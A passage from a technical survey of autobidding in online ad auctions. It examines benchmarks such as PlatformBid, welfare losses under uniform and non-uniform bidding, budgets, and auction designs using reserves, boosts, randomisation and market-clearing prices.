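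However, the agents may also have taken good clicks from ads outside the test. The trial lasted only one day, and the paper doesn't explain how it separated the auctions and budgets of the versions it compared. The trial also doesn't show that independent agents lowered welfare, since they did better than the keyword bids they replaced.

### Simulating all the bidders at once

*AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers outside the platforms run experiments with many agents. It provides a simulator and a dataset based on Alibaba's advertising traffic. The dataset covers 10 million slots and 48 agents over 21 periods, each divided into 48 steps. A generative model produced the slots to protect user data. The simulator treats predicted click and conversion rates as accurate, so it cannot show losses from wrong predictions.

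Su and colleagues ranked algorithms by letting agents of seven types bid together and rotating them among the advertisers over seven rounds, so that no type always had a large budget. If several agents used the same algorithm, only the best one counted. This test shows which algorithm can win in a mixed market, but not what happens when everyone adopts it.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *PlatformBid*, a benchmark presented at the KDD 2026 conference, address this question with AuctionNet's data. They describe AuctionNet's own protocol as a replay against fixed bids, which does not match the evaluation that Su and colleagues describe. In PlatformBid, 48 advertisers bid at once in generalised second-price auctions, under three settings:

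- All 48 use the same algorithm.
- 24 use the algorithm under test, and 24 use a basic Decision Transformer, a model that generates bidding decisions from the sequence of earlier ones.
- All 48 use the same algorithm, but seven have double budgets, as they might during a sales event.

An advertiser's score equals its conversions if its cost per conversion is within its target. Otherwise the score is

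conversions × (target cost ÷ actual cost)².

An advertiser that gets 100 conversions at 25% above its target cost scores 64.

PlatformBid also sets a floor price at 80% of the lowest cost that would have won the slot in the original data. If the highest bid is below the floor, the slot stays unsold. This discourages agents from learning to bid low together, but lower totals can then come from unsold slots as well as from misallocation. The level of the floor can also change the ranking. On the dataset with rare conversions, a Decision Transformer trained to maximise the score beat BidFlow, the paper's own algorithm, 43.91 to 35.97 in the half-and-half setting. With the floor at 85%, BidFlow led 31.96 to 25.79. Yang and colleagues attribute the Decision Transformer's earlier lead to a pattern of low bids among similar agents.

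PlatformBid does not compute the best allocation, so it can compare algorithms but cannot show how much value any of them loses. It also counts every conversion equally, whereas liquid welfare would give a conversion twice the weight if the advertiser were willing to pay $40 for it rather than $20.

### A dilemma in the benchmark's results

PlatformBid's results resemble a prisoner's dilemma when conversions are frequent. The table gives averages per advertiser for GAVE and GAS, two extensions of the Decision Transformer, and for BidFlow. If every advertiser keeps using the basic Decision Transformer, they average 347.79 conversions and a score of 287.62.

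| New algorithm | Measure | Half switch: the switchers | Half switch: the others | All switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVE | Conversions | 355.71 | 304.43 | 334.52 |
| GAVE | Score | 287.78 | 237.78 | 241.57 |
| GAS | Conversions | 340.38 | 354.72 | 353.00 |
| GAS | Score | 315.81 | 316.05 | 314.27 |
| BidFlow | Conversions | 346.88 | 349.04 | 358.90 |
| BidFlow | Score | 312.69 | 304.97 | 348.04 |

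Yang and colleagues report the switchers' average and the overall average, which together give the average for the others. With GAVE, for example, the others' average is 2 × 330.07 − 355.71 = 304.43.

Suppose two groups of 24 advertisers each choose between the Decision Transformer and GAVE. If the other group stays on the Decision Transformer, switching to GAVE raises a group's average conversions from 347.79 to 355.71. If the other group has switched, switching too raises them from 304.43 to 334.52. Each group therefore gains by switching whatever the other does, yet when both switch, they get 3.8% fewer conversions than if neither had. They also spend more, using practically all of their budgets on average instead of 96%.

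The loss from universal adoption is the best-supported part of this argument, because both averages cover all 48 advertisers. The first group's incentive to switch is less certain. Yang and colleagues don't report how many conversions the 24 switchers had when everyone used the Decision Transformer. If those 24 tend to win more conversions whichever bidder they use, the apparent gain of 7.92 could come from the choice of advertisers. Swapping the two groups and repeating the run would settle whether it does. The gain also nearly vanishes under the benchmark's own score, which rises by only 0.16 for the first group to switch, while universal adoption cuts it by 16%. On the dataset with rare conversions, universal GAVE wins more conversions than the universal Decision Transformer, 21.56 against 15.65.

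GAS, by contrast, raises average conversions by 1.5%, to 353.00, when everyone uses it. But conversions would fall to 340.38 for the first group to switch and rise to 354.72 for the group that stayed behind. Advertisers who choose for themselves and look only at conversions might therefore never adopt an algorithm that would benefit them all. When measured by the score, the first group gains about 28 points and the others gain as much. Whether advertisers have a reason to adopt a newer algorithm can therefore depend on whether they care about missed cost targets.

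Kuaishou, the Chinese video platform where several of the paper's authors work, also tested BidFlow live for 13 days against a heavily tuned Decision Transformer. Each algorithm had its own isolated third of the traffic. If only one algorithm bids in each isolated part, the test is closer to universal adoption than to the half-and-half setting, which is the comparison Yang and colleagues make. Revenue rose by 0.30%, and a measure called target cost rose by 0.68%. If target cost is conversions multiplied by each advertiser's target price, as its name suggests, it is close to liquid welfare before the budget cap. The 0.68% gain is much smaller than the 3.2% rise in conversions in the simulation, probably in part because the live baseline was stronger.

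### Does low variance mean cooperation?

Yang and colleagues also examine how much the ratio of actual to target cost per conversion varies among advertisers. They find that algorithms with low variance tend to score high when everyone uses them, and conclude that low variance indicates cooperation and high variance indicates destructive competition.

The correlation is partly due to how the score is calculated. The score penalises advertisers that exceed their targets, so an algorithm with a few very large misses tends to have both high variance and a low score, whether or not its agents harm each other. Low variance can also mean that all advertisers miss by a similar amount. With frequent conversions, BCQ, an older reinforcement-learning method, has the same variance as the Decision Transformer, 0.06. But 81% of BCQ's advertisers exceed their target, and it scores 169.60, compared with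 287.62 for the Decision Transformer. The feedback controller has the highest variance, at 0.69, but its advertisers spend only 54% of their budgets on average, so over-competition does not seem to have exhausted those budgets. With rare conversions, GAVE has one of the two lowest variances and one of the three lowest scores.

The half-and-half setting tests this more directly by showing how the 24 advertisers on the Decision Transformer fare when the others change algorithm. When conversions are frequent, they average 337.80 conversions if the other half uses the feedback controller and 300.76 if it uses BCQ. BCQ, which has the lower variance, thus harms its rivals more. Some low-variance algorithms, such as GAS, leave their rivals better off, but a platform can only find that out by measuring the rivals' results.

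## Deciding how much freedom each bidding agent gets

A platform that runs its advertisers' agents also decides how finely each agent can vary its bids. It can hold an agent to one multiplier, allow a different multiplier for each group of auctions, or let the agent choose every bid separately. In a second-price auction, the choice makes no difference to agents that bid well, because one multiplier is already optimal. In a first-price auction, agents with return targets and no budgets waste none of the achievable value if each uses one multiplier, but can waste up to half of it if they all bid freely. Each agent still has an incentive to bid freely. If agents have budgets, using one multiplier can waste more value than bidding freely.

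### Why one multiplier protects a first-price market

In a first-price auction, an agent with a multiplier above 1 pays more than its value for everything it wins. An agent with a return target that wins anything must therefore have a multiplier of 1 or less, so no winning bid exceeds the winner's value. Any agent can then set its multiplier to 1 and win every slot for which it is the rightful winner, paying exactly what those slots are worth. At equilibrium, it must already be winning at least that much value. Summed over all agents, this value equals the best possible welfare, so the price of anarchy is 1. Kroll and colleagues credit this result to a 2021 paper by Deng and co-authors.

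Bidding separately on each slot removes the protection that a single multiplier provides. In the earlier two-slot market, bidder 1 values slot A at 1 and slot B at 0.1, while bidder 2 values them at 0 and 1. Suppose both slots are now sold by first-price auction and bidder 2 bids 1 for B. If bidder 1 had to use one multiplier for both slots, it would need a multiplier above 10 to win B. It would then pay more than 11 in total for slots it values at 1.1, which would break its constraint.

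With separate bids, bidder 1 can offer almost nothing for A, where it has no rival, and 1.01 for B. It wins both slots for about 1.01. Bidder 2 cannot win B back without paying more than the slot is worth to it, and it has no surplus from other slots to cover the difference. Welfare falls from 2 to 1.1. If both agents had used a multiplier of 1, the platform would have collected 2, so its revenue also falls by almost half.

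*Autobidder's Dilemma* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. If rivals' bids stay fixed, an agent with more freedom never does worse, but the market as a whole can do worse when all agents have more freedom.

The comparison is loose, because the advertisers cannot all end up with less value than under uniform bidding, at least when they have only return targets and each settles on fixed bids. Suppose they all did lose value. Every misplaced slot is one advertiser's gain and another's loss, at the same price, so total spending on gained slots equals the total price of lost slots. At least one advertiser must therefore be spending at least as much on the slots it gained as its lost slots now cost. It could give up the gained slots, buy back the lost ones at practically their current price and end up with more value, so the market was not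 at equilibrium. Free bidding therefore leaves at least one advertiser with as much value as before, so that advertiser has no reason to want the limit back.

### Slices between the two extremes

To study what lies between one multiplier and complete freedom, Deng and colleagues divide the auctions into slices. An agent must use one multiplier within a slice but can use different ones in different slices. Two definitions describe how evenly the bidders share a slice:

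- A bidder's **market share** in a slice is the value of the slots there for which it is the rightful winner, divided by the best possible welfare of the whole market.
- The **balancedness** of a slice is the smallest market share of any bidder competing in it, divided by the sum of all the shares in it. It is at most ½, which requires two bidders with equal shares.

The following market, adapted from the paper's proof, has three bidders and three slices, each with a balancedness of ½.

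| Slice | First slot | Second slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worth 1 to bidder 1 | Worth 1 to bidder 3 and 0.414 to bidder 1 |
| 2 | Worth 1 to bidder 2 | Worth 1 to bidder 3 and 0.414 to bidder 2 |
| 3 | Worth 2 to bidder 1 | Worth 2 to bidder 2 |

The best possible welfare is 8. Bidder 1 has no rival for its slot in slice 3, so it pays almost nothing there and has slack of 2. To take bidder 3's slot in slice 1, it has to bid 1 for a slot worth 0.414 to it, which takes a multiplier of about 2.414. The same multiplier applies to its own slot in that slice, so it pays 2.414 there. It pays 3.414 in total for a value of 1.414, and the difference of 2 uses up its slack exactly. Bidder 2 does the same in slice 2. Bidder 3 gets nothing, and welfare falls to 6.83, a loss of about 15%.

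Balance limits the damage because an aggressive bidder must also overpay for the slots in the slice that it would have won anyway. Here bidder 1 spends 1.41 of its slack on such a slot and only 0.59 on the slot it takes from another bidder.

Splitting a slice removes this cost. Suppose bidders 1 and 2 value bidder 3's slots at only 0.1. With the original slices, each would need a multiplier of 10 to win one and would pay 11 for a value of 1.1, far more than its slack allows. Bidder 3 therefore keeps its slots, and welfare is 8. If the platform splits slices 1 and 2 into single slots, bidder 1 can pay almost nothing for its own slot and just over 1 for bidder 3's. Bidder 2 can do the same, so welfare falls to 6.2.

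The main theorem uses a single number t, the unbalancedness, which combines the balancedness of all slices, weighted by their size. Among all markets with an unbalancedness of at most t, the worst equilibrium achieves exactly 1 − t/2 of the best possible welfare. Splitting a slice never lowers t, and making a slice more balanced never raises it. If every slice has the same balancedness b, then t = 1 − √b and the price of anarchy is 2/(1 + √b).

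| Balancedness of every slice | Price of anarchy | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 34% |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 15% |

The last row differs from the paper's own figure. Deng and colleagues state that t is at least 2/5 whenever there are two or more slices, which would cap the guarantee at 80%. But their formula puts t at about 0.29 for perfectly balanced slices, so the guarantee is about 85%, as in the market above. With either figure, the guarantee drops sharply from 100% when there is a second slice, because an agent can then save money in one slice and overpay in another.

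The theorem assumes that an agent uses a multiplier below 1 in a slice only if it already wins every slot there for which it is the rightful winner. A value maximiser may instead prefer to give up one of those slots and spend the slack in another slice. Suppose a slice contains a slot worth 10 to an agent, with no rival, and a slot worth 1, for which a rival bids 0.95. Winning both takes a multiplier above 0.95 and costs about 10.45, which leaves slack of 0.55. Winning only the first costs almost nothing and leaves slack of about 10. If that slack buys more than 1 of value in another slice, the agent will give up the second slot. The general first-price bound of 2 still holds, but the better guarantees for balanced slices do not.

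Balancedness is also a demanding measure, because it depends on the weakest bidder in a slice. With 15 competitors it can be at most 1/15, which allows a loss of 37%. A single competitor that is never the rightful winner makes it zero. Most slices on a real platform would probably score close to zero, so the theorem is more useful for showing whether a change strengthens or weakens the guarantee than for predicting a loss.

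### How much freedom cost in simulations

The theory followed an experiment in which Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions*, simulated 100 markets, each with 100 advertisers and a million searches. Every search had four ad slots, and up to 15 of the most relevant advertisers competed for them. The advertisers had return targets but no budgets. The simulation made different searches suit different advertisers, because identical advertisers would settle on the same multiplier and lose nothing.

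The searches formed nested groups, and similar searches attracted similar advertisers. An agent used either one multiplier for all searches or a separate one for each group, at three levels of detail. It calculated how much value and spending each multiplier would bring in each group, then raised its multipliers step by step, always where extra value cost least, until it reached its return target. All agents adjusted to one another over 25 rounds.

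The table shows the change compared with one multiplier per agent. Welfare here is value minus an assumed cost to users of seeing the ads, and profit is the platform's revenue minus the same cost.

| Format | Measure | Coarse groups | Medium groups | Fine groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Welfare | −0.22% | −0.55% | −1.02% |
| First-price | Profit | −0.25% | −0.75% | −1.28% |
| Generalised second-price | Welfare | −0.05% | −0.18% | −0.35% |
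| Generalised second-price | Profit | −0.02% | +0.02% | +0.51% |
| VCG | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving agents more freedom lowered welfare in first-price and generalised second-price auctions, where using one multiplier is not optimal, but had no effect in VCG auctions, where using one is optimal. The losses were small, and the sudden drop in the theoretical guarantee did not appear in these averages. The auction format had a larger effect, with welfare in first-price auctions 4.6% higher than in generalised second-price auctions when each agent had one multiplier, and 3.9% higher with the finest groups.

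Complete freedom might lower welfare by more than 1%, since the loss roughly doubled with each level and no agent ever chose a separate bid for every auction. The results for the generalised second-price auction are also less certain. Profit rose there while welfare fell, which Deng and colleagues take as a sign that some agents had not settled at their return targets. The data are synthetic, with perfectly accurate predictions of each ad's value.

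### Budgets can reverse the advice

An agent with a budget may be unable to win anything with one multiplier. Liaw and colleagues prove this in their 2023 paper on budgets. With ten bidders and ten slots, the market in their proof looks like this.

| | Budget | Value of the shared slot | Value of other slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | No limit | $1.01 | $0.02 each |
| Bidders 2 to 10 | $1 each | $100 | $1 for its own slot, $0 for the rest |

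Bidder 1 uses a multiplier of 1. Bidder 2 has to bid more than 2 cents to win its own slot, so it needs a multiplier above 0.02. But it would then bid more than $2 for the shared slot, win it and exceed its $1 budget. It has to keep its multiplier at about 0.01 to avoid winning the shared slot, and then it bids only 1 cent for its own. Bidders 3 to 10 have the same problem. Bidder 1 therefore wins every slot, for a liquid welfare of $1.19. If each of the others had its own slot, liquid welfare would be $10.01, more than eight times as much. With suitable values, the ratio can get arbitrarily close to the number of bidders, so the price of anarchy has no upper limit as more bidders join.

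With separate bids, bidders 2 to 10 could each offer up to $1 for their own slot and stay out of the shared one. Even if bidder 1 then got the shared slot for free, its slack would cover only one of the other nine slots. In general, separate bids bring the price of anarchy back to 2, measured against the best allocation without lotteries.

The problem arises because an agent's spending jumps from nothing to more than its budget at a single multiplier. This would still happen if the shared slot, which is worth a hundred times a bidder's budget, were replaced with 1,000 slots each worth a thousandth as much. Any multiplier that wins one of them wins them all, for a total of more than $1.01, which exceeds the $1 budget. On a real platform, rival bids vary from slot to slot, so spending usually rises more gradually. An agent that stops bidding when its money runs out, or enters only a random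 share of auctions, would also win something.

Kroll and colleagues use a similar workaround in their proof for utility maximisers whose budgets limit average spending. A bidder that cannot afford a good bid every time uses it only some of the time and otherwise stays out. Under those assumptions, the price of anarchy is 2.188 with uniform bidding, the same as with separate bids. The table compares the worst cases in first-price auctions.

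| Bidders | One multiplier | Separate bids |
|---|---|---|
| Value maximisers with return targets | 1 | 2 |
| Value maximisers with return targets and budgets, compared with the best allocation without lotteries | n bidders: n | 2 |
| Utility maximisers | 1.582 | 1.582 |
| Utility maximisers with budgets | 2.188 | 2.188 |

So the case for uniform bidding depends on the first row. If most campaigns run out of budget before they reach their return target, or if advertisers care about money left over, limiting the agents does not improve the guarantee and may make it much worse.

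### Would advertisers accept the limit?

Under uniform bidding in first-price auctions, agents with return targets pay the full value of every slot they win, even where nobody else bids, because their multipliers settle at 1. In the two-slot market, bidder 1 pays 1 for slot A although its only rival bids 0. Such an advertiser has reason to look for a way around uniform bidding even if it doesn't want slot B.

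One such way is for Bidder 1 to split its campaign in two, with a very high return target for A and a very low one for B. Each campaign would use a single multiplier, and together they would reproduce the separate bids. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) note in *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* that advertisers could gain from splitting campaigns like this, but leave it out of their model. An outside bidding firm that sets its own bids doesn't need to split campaigns, although it needs good estimates of rival bids to profit from bidding separately.

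If only some advertisers get around the limit, the result can be worse than if all of them did. When the two-slot market gains a slot C, worth 1 to bidder 2 and nothing to bidder 1, welfare is 3 with one multiplier each. If only bidder 1 can bid separately on each slot, it pays almost nothing for A and takes B for just over 1. Bidder 2 cannot respond, because any multiplier above 1 makes it overpay for both of its slots, and welfare drops to 2.1. If bidder 2 can bid separately too, it defends itself by saving money on C and offering 1.11 for B, which is more than bidder 1 can afford, and welfare returns to 3. Yang and colleagues' half-and-half setting is a suitable test for this kind of harm.

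When both agents are free, payments to the platform fall from 3 to about 1.1, although no value is lost. Advertisers might reasonably suspect that a limit presented as protecting welfare mainly protects the platform's revenue.

A platform that can enforce one multiplier on its own auctions still can't control what its advertisers do elsewhere. An advertiser that buys on two platforms can set a different target on each, so each platform works like a slice. In the model of Aggarwal and colleagues, advertisers shift their targets until an extra unit of value costs the same on every platform. This puts first-price auctions at a disadvantage, because winning an extra slot can cost more in them. Suppose an agent wins 100 slots at $1 each and has to bid $1.01 everywhere to win one more. In a second-price auction, the extra slot costs at most $1.01. In a first-price auction, the agent also pays a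 cent more for each of the other 100, so the extra slot costs $2.01.

As a result, switching to first-price auctions can raise revenue at first and lower it later. The agents adjust quickly to the new rule, but advertisers take longer to notice that they get less from the platform and to change their targets. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that ending a test too early could lead a platform to choose the wrong auction. In their model, second-price auctions earn more in the long run if advertisers respond strongly to prices and compete closely for the same slots, provided that second-price auctions don't waste too much value.

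### Choosing the slices

A platform that uses first-price auctions should first find out which constraint binds for most of its spending. Where return targets bind, a few broad slices are safer than many narrow ones. It also matters which searches are grouped together. A shoe shop, for example, may face little competition for searches on its own name and a lot for "running shoes". If these searches are in separate slices, the shop can save money on the first and use it to overbid on the second. Putting them in one slice makes this harder, because the shop can then raise its bids on "running shoes" only by paying more for its own name too. The shop is likely to object, and it could get around the restriction by splitting its campaign, so the platform would have to apply the multiplier to the advertiser's whole account.

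Where budgets bind, agents need enough freedom to avoid slots that would use up their money at once. A platform can give each agent more than one multiplier or let it sit out a share of the auctions. Sitting out changes less and keeps the single multiplier, which is also worth keeping for predictability. Kroll and colleagues cite work by Conitzer and co-authors on first-price markets where each agent has a budget and uses one multiplier. The equilibrium in these markets always exists, is unique and is quick to compute, so a platform could forecast the effect of a change in budgets. However, this equilibrium describes a market in balance and does not assume that each agent bids in its own best interest.

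## Changing the auction rules: reserve prices, boosts and randomisation

A platform that cannot enforce limits on agents' bids can instead change what those bids win and cost. In second-price auctions, agents use slack from cheap slots to displace rightful winners. The platform can reduce this slack by charging more for the cheap slots, or limit the damage it does by making displacement more expensive.

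### Reserve prices

In the two-slot second-price market, bidder 1 values slot A at 1 and slot B at 0.1, while bidder 2 values B at 1. Bidder 1 gets A for free, so it can afford to pay 1 for B and still meet its return target. If the platform sets a reserve price of 0.5 on A, bidder 1 would have to pay 1.5 for both slots, which are worth only 1.1 to it, and would miss its target. Bidder 2 therefore wins B, and welfare is 2 instead of 1.1.

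The reserve still leaves bidder 1 with slack of 0.5. This is too little to win B, but only because B is a single slot. If B were split into 100 slots, each worth a hundredth as much, and bidder 1 bid on each separately, it could win 55 of them. Welfare would then be about 1.5.

In *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* (2021), Balseiro, Deng and colleagues work out how much reserves help in general. The platform needs a signal, such as a machine-learned prediction, of what each slot is worth to each bidder. The signal must be lower than the true value but at least a fraction γ of it. The platform uses this signal as the bidder's reserve in that auction, so two bidders for the same slot can face different reserves. To express the signal in dollars, the platform must also know the advertiser's return target.

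In second-price and VCG auctions, the price of anarchy is then at most 2 − γ. For single slots, the proof extends the earlier overpayment argument. A rightful winner pays at least γ times its value, so the slack from such slots is at most (1 − γ)W, where W is the welfare the market reaches. The welfare loss is at most the overpayments, which this slack must cover, so the best possible welfare is at most (2 − γ)W. Revenue is at least γ times the best possible welfare. The guarantees hold for value maximisers, utility maximisers and hybrids, and don't require equilibrium.

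Reserves also transfer money from advertisers to the platform. If every reserve in the two-slot market is half the bidder's value and both agents bid their values, the platform collects 1 instead of 0.1, and the advertisers keep a surplus of 1 instead of 1.9. That is still more than the 0.1 they kept in the bad equilibrium, where the platform also collected 1.

Reserves reduce the price of anarchy to 1/γ in generalised second-price auctions, where bidding by value maximisers can otherwise lose almost all the welfare. In the earlier example, an insurer bid $0 although it valued the top slot at $100. With a reserve of $50, the insurer has to bid at least $50 to get any slot, and the toy shop that took the top slot for free would have to pay $50 for $1 of value.

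| γ | Second-price or VCG, reserves | Second-price or VCG, reserves and boosts | Generalised second-price or first-price, reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.54 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

First-price auctions already have a bound of 2 at equilibrium for value maximisers, so the last column improves their guarantee only when γ is above 0.5.

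None of these figures account for budgets. Suppose a florist with a $3 budget is the only bidder for ten slots, each worth $1 to it. At a reserve of $0.50 it can buy only six, and four stay empty. Liquid welfare is $3 with or without the reserve, but the total value of the slots it wins falls from $10 to $6.

### When a reserve is too high

If the platform overestimates the value of slot A and sets a reserve of 1.2, bidder 1 cannot buy A without missing its target. The slot stays unsold and welfare is 1, less than the 1.1 in the equilibrium the reserve was meant to prevent. With a single bidder and a single slot, a reserve above value reduces welfare to zero. An agent with slack from other slots might pay a reserve above value, but a utility maximiser would not.

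The remedy is to scale predictions down. If they can be wrong by up to 20% in either direction, dividing them by slightly more than 1.2 gives signals between about 67% and 100% of value. The price of anarchy is then at most about 1.33. But the platform has to know the largest possible overestimate, as Balseiro and colleagues acknowledge. If predictions are occasionally five times too high, the platform must either cut all its reserves to a fifth of the predictions or accept some unsold slots.

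The effect of an error also depends on whether the agents use the same predictions used to set the reserve price. If the bid and the reserve price are based on the same overestimate, the agent buys the slot, but the advertiser gets less than it paid for. Slots go unsold when the two predictions differ, as they may when an outside firm does the bidding.

### Boosts

A boost is an amount the platform adds to a bid when ranking bidders. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021) studies boosts based on value. In a second-price auction with boosts, the bidder with the highest score (bid plus boost) wins and pays the second-highest score minus its own boost, or nothing if the result is negative. The auction stays truthful because the winner's own bid still doesn't affect its price.

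Suppose each boost equals the bidder's value. Bidder 2 bids 1 for slot B, so its score is 2. Bidder 1's boost on B is only 0.1, so it would have to bid more than 1.9 to win and would pay 1.9. That is more than bidder 1's total value of 1.1, so bidder 2 keeps the slot.

If boosts are c times value, an agent that displaces a rightful winner pays at least that winner's value plus c times the value lost. It therefore overpays by at least (1 + c) times the loss, so a given amount of slack allows only 1/(1 + c) as much loss as it would without boosts. The price of anarchy is at most (c + 2)/(c + 1), which is 1.5 for c = 1 and 1.1 for c = 9. Like the result for reserves, this bound holds even when bids are not in equilibrium.

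A large c reduces revenue because the platform subtracts the boost from the price. If two agents bid their values of 10 and 8, the winner pays 8 − 2c, so at c = 4 the slot is free. As c grows without limit, the guaranteed welfare approaches the maximum and revenue approaches zero.

Boosts tolerate errors better than reserves do, because a wrong boost can result in the wrong winner but cannot leave a slot unsold. Only differences between boosts matter, so an error that adds the same amount to every bidder's boost changes nothing. Errors do harm when they make bidders with different values look alike. Suppose bidder 1 values slot A at slightly more than 0.5 and slot B at 0.5, bidder 2 values only B, at 1, and the model predicts that both value B at 0.5. The boosts cancel out, and bidder 1 wins both slots and pays 1. Welfare is about 1 instead of 1.5.

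Balseiro and colleagues prove that suitably scaled boosts have the same bound as reserves, 2 − γ. For boosts, γ compares the lowest and highest ratios of signal to value, so the signals can be too high or too low. Boosts alone give no revenue guarantee, but combining them with reserves restores the guarantee and gives the lower bounds in the table.

Budgets require a different kind of boost, because the bidder with the highest value may have run out of money. In Deng and colleagues' design, the platform first chooses a benchmark allocation that takes budgets into account. In a single-slot auction, the benchmark's winner gets a boost of c times its value and the others get none. The bound of (c + 2)/(c + 1) then applies relative to the benchmark's welfare. If the benchmark reaches only 90% of the best possible liquid welfare, the guaranteed welfare is also only 90% of what it would be with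 an optimal benchmark. The platform therefore needs to know budgets as well as values, and it needs a good benchmark for the whole market.

### What reserves and boosts achieved in simulations

Balseiro and colleagues tested both tools in VCG auctions, using data from a major search engine and artificial return targets. All bidders were value maximisers without budgets. The table shows each tool's welfare gain over the ordinary auction as a share of the largest possible gain, averaged over ten runs.

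| γ | Reserves | Boosts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 37% | 23% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 34% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 59% | 48% | 68% |

Revenue also improved, and its gap shrank by between 24% and 60%. Reserves had no immediate effect on welfare, but the agents then lost slack and lowered their multipliers towards 1, which improved the allocation. Boosts improved the allocation immediately, but the agents undid part of the gain by raising their multipliers.

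These results provide little evidence about noisy predictions. For γ = 0.5, the simulated signals clustered around 75% of the true value, with a standard deviation of only one percentage point, so multiplying them by a constant would make them almost exact. A real prediction model may be right on average but badly wrong about individual slots, which is more dangerous for reserves.

Deng and colleagues ran similar simulations with budgets. In VCG auctions, boosts proportional to value raised welfare by at most 2.25%, at c = 0.6, and larger boosts did less well because they ignored budgets. Boosts based on the benchmark raised welfare by 7.28% at c = 0.6 and by 8.20% at c = 1.5. The last two figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers derived the budgets from the benchmark so that the benchmark would be optimal, while a real platform would have to estimate its benchmark.

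Revenue fell at first under every boost, then recovered as the agents adjusted and ended above its starting level. At c = 1.5, the benchmark boosts raised revenue by 7.08%. A platform that judged a live test by its first few days could therefore reject a change that would have increased its revenue.

### Randomisation

An exchange that receives bids from outside firms may not know what slots are worth to their clients. Mehta asked whether an auction can beat the bound of 2 using the bids alone. The proposed rule for two bidders works as follows:

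- If the higher bid is at least 1.703 times the lower one, the higher bidder wins.
- Otherwise, the higher bidder wins with a probability of 60% and the lower bidder with 40%.

Under the prices that keep this rule truthful, an outright winner pays about 1.12 times the losing bid. A bidder that outbids the rightful winner by a wide margin therefore pays more than in a second-price auction, and one that outbids it by a narrow margin wins only some of the time. In the two-slot market, bidder 1 can no longer afford to win B outright. With a multiplier of 17, it wins B 60% of the time, and expected welfare is 1.46 instead of 1.1. Across all two-bidder markets, the price of anarchy is about 1.896.

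The rule lowers welfare when bids are close and already in the right order. If two agents bid their values of 10 and 9, the slot yields an average value of 9.6 instead of 10. Expected revenue is about 6.3, compared with 9 in a second-price auction, though agents that gain slack from lower prices will raise their bids. On a platform whose agents use similar multipliers, randomisation could easily lower welfare overall.

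Liaw and colleagues improve the factor to 1.8, again for two bidders, with a randomised first-price auction, in which the winner pays its bid. The higher bidder wins with probability ½(1 + ln β/ln α), where β is the ratio of the higher bid to the lower and α is the ratio at which it wins outright. If α is 4, for example, a bid twice as high as its rival's wins 75% of the time. The same odds with truthful prices give a factor of only 1.98, so much of the improvement comes from the pricing.

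Neither rule uses predicted values, so the auction adds no prediction error. But the improvement shrinks as more bidders compete for each slot. Mehta states that the analysis extends to any fixed number of bidders with a factor below 2, but gives no figures. Liaw and colleagues prove that with 2k bidders, the price of anarchy is at least 2(k + 1)/(k + 2), which is 1.71 for ten bidders and 1.96 for a hundred. This bound applies to auctions that treat bidders alike, use only their bids and charge only the winner, under mild conditions on how the odds of winning and prices respond to bids.

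### A proportional auction that charges losers

An ad slot can't be divided, so a proportional auction awards it by lottery, with each bidder's chance of winning equal to its share of the total bids. Bids of $3 and $1 give chances of 75% and 25%. Nguyễn (2026), in *Efficiency of Proportional Mechanisms in Online Auto-Bidding Advertising*, proves that the standard version, in which bidders pay their bids, has a price of anarchy of 2 even when bidders have both budgets and return targets.

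Nguyễn then changes the payment and obtains a bound of 1 + O(1)/(n − 1) for n bidders. The proof allows 1 + 1/(n − 1), which is 2 for two bidders and 1.11 for ten. At that setting, a bidder's expected payment for a slot is

(sum of the others' bids) × (sum of all bids).

Let B be the sum of all bids. Under this formula, every bidder can buy a larger share of a slot at the same rate, B² per whole slot. A bidder with money left keeps raising its bid until B² is at least its value. All bidders together pay (n − 1)B², so the slot brings in at least n − 1 times the value of any bidder with money left. In the second-price proof, a misplaced slot brings in that value only once. The possible loss is therefore at most revenue divided by n − 1.

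But bidders pay even if they bid zero. If three bidders bid 0.2, 0.1 and 0, they pay 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, so the one with no chance of winning pays the most. The theorem by Liaw and colleagues doesn't apply to this design because it assumes that losers pay nothing. Nguyễn instead attributes the difference to payments that exceed bids, and proposes a variant with a publicly known cap on bids that is meant to prevent them, but its formula still charges bidders who bid zero.

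Without budgets, there may be no equilibrium to which the bound applies, although Nguyễn states that one always exists. Suppose three value maximisers with return targets each value a single slot at 1. While B is less than 1, each gains by bidding more, because a larger share costs less than it is worth. Once B reaches 1, they pay at least 2 in total for a slot worth 1, so at least one of them misses its target. The low bound therefore seems relevant only where budgets limit bids.

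The platform needs only the bids and the number of bidders, so errors in its own value predictions don't matter. The paper gives no separate guarantee for revenue. Advertisers would probably object to paying for slots they did not want. If they left those auctions, there would be fewer bidders and the guarantee would be weaker.

Whether an auction can guarantee a factor below 2 in general therefore depends on the information and rules it may use. Good value signals make this possible, at least for agents with return targets. An auction that sees only bids, treats bidders alike and charges only winners cannot stay below 2 by a fixed margin as the number of bidders grows. These results leave open the best factor for a given number of bidders, though for two bidders it lies between 1.33 and 1.8.

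### Market-clearing prices

Liu, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers*, have the platform choose the multipliers itself. Advertisers report their budgets and return targets, which only they know, and the platform supplies the values. It then finds prices at which the advertisers want to buy exactly the slots on sale, by solving

minimise Σⱼ pⱼ − Σᵢ Bᵢ log kᵢ

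subject to pⱼ ≥ kᵢvᵢⱼ and kᵢ ≤ 1 for every advertiser i and slot j.

Here kᵢ is advertiser i's multiplier, Bᵢ is its budget, vᵢⱼ is its rescaled value for slot j, and pⱼ is the slot's price. The first constraint makes each price equal to the highest bid, so the result is a first-price auction with uniform bidding. If several advertisers tie, the platform decides how to split the slot among them.

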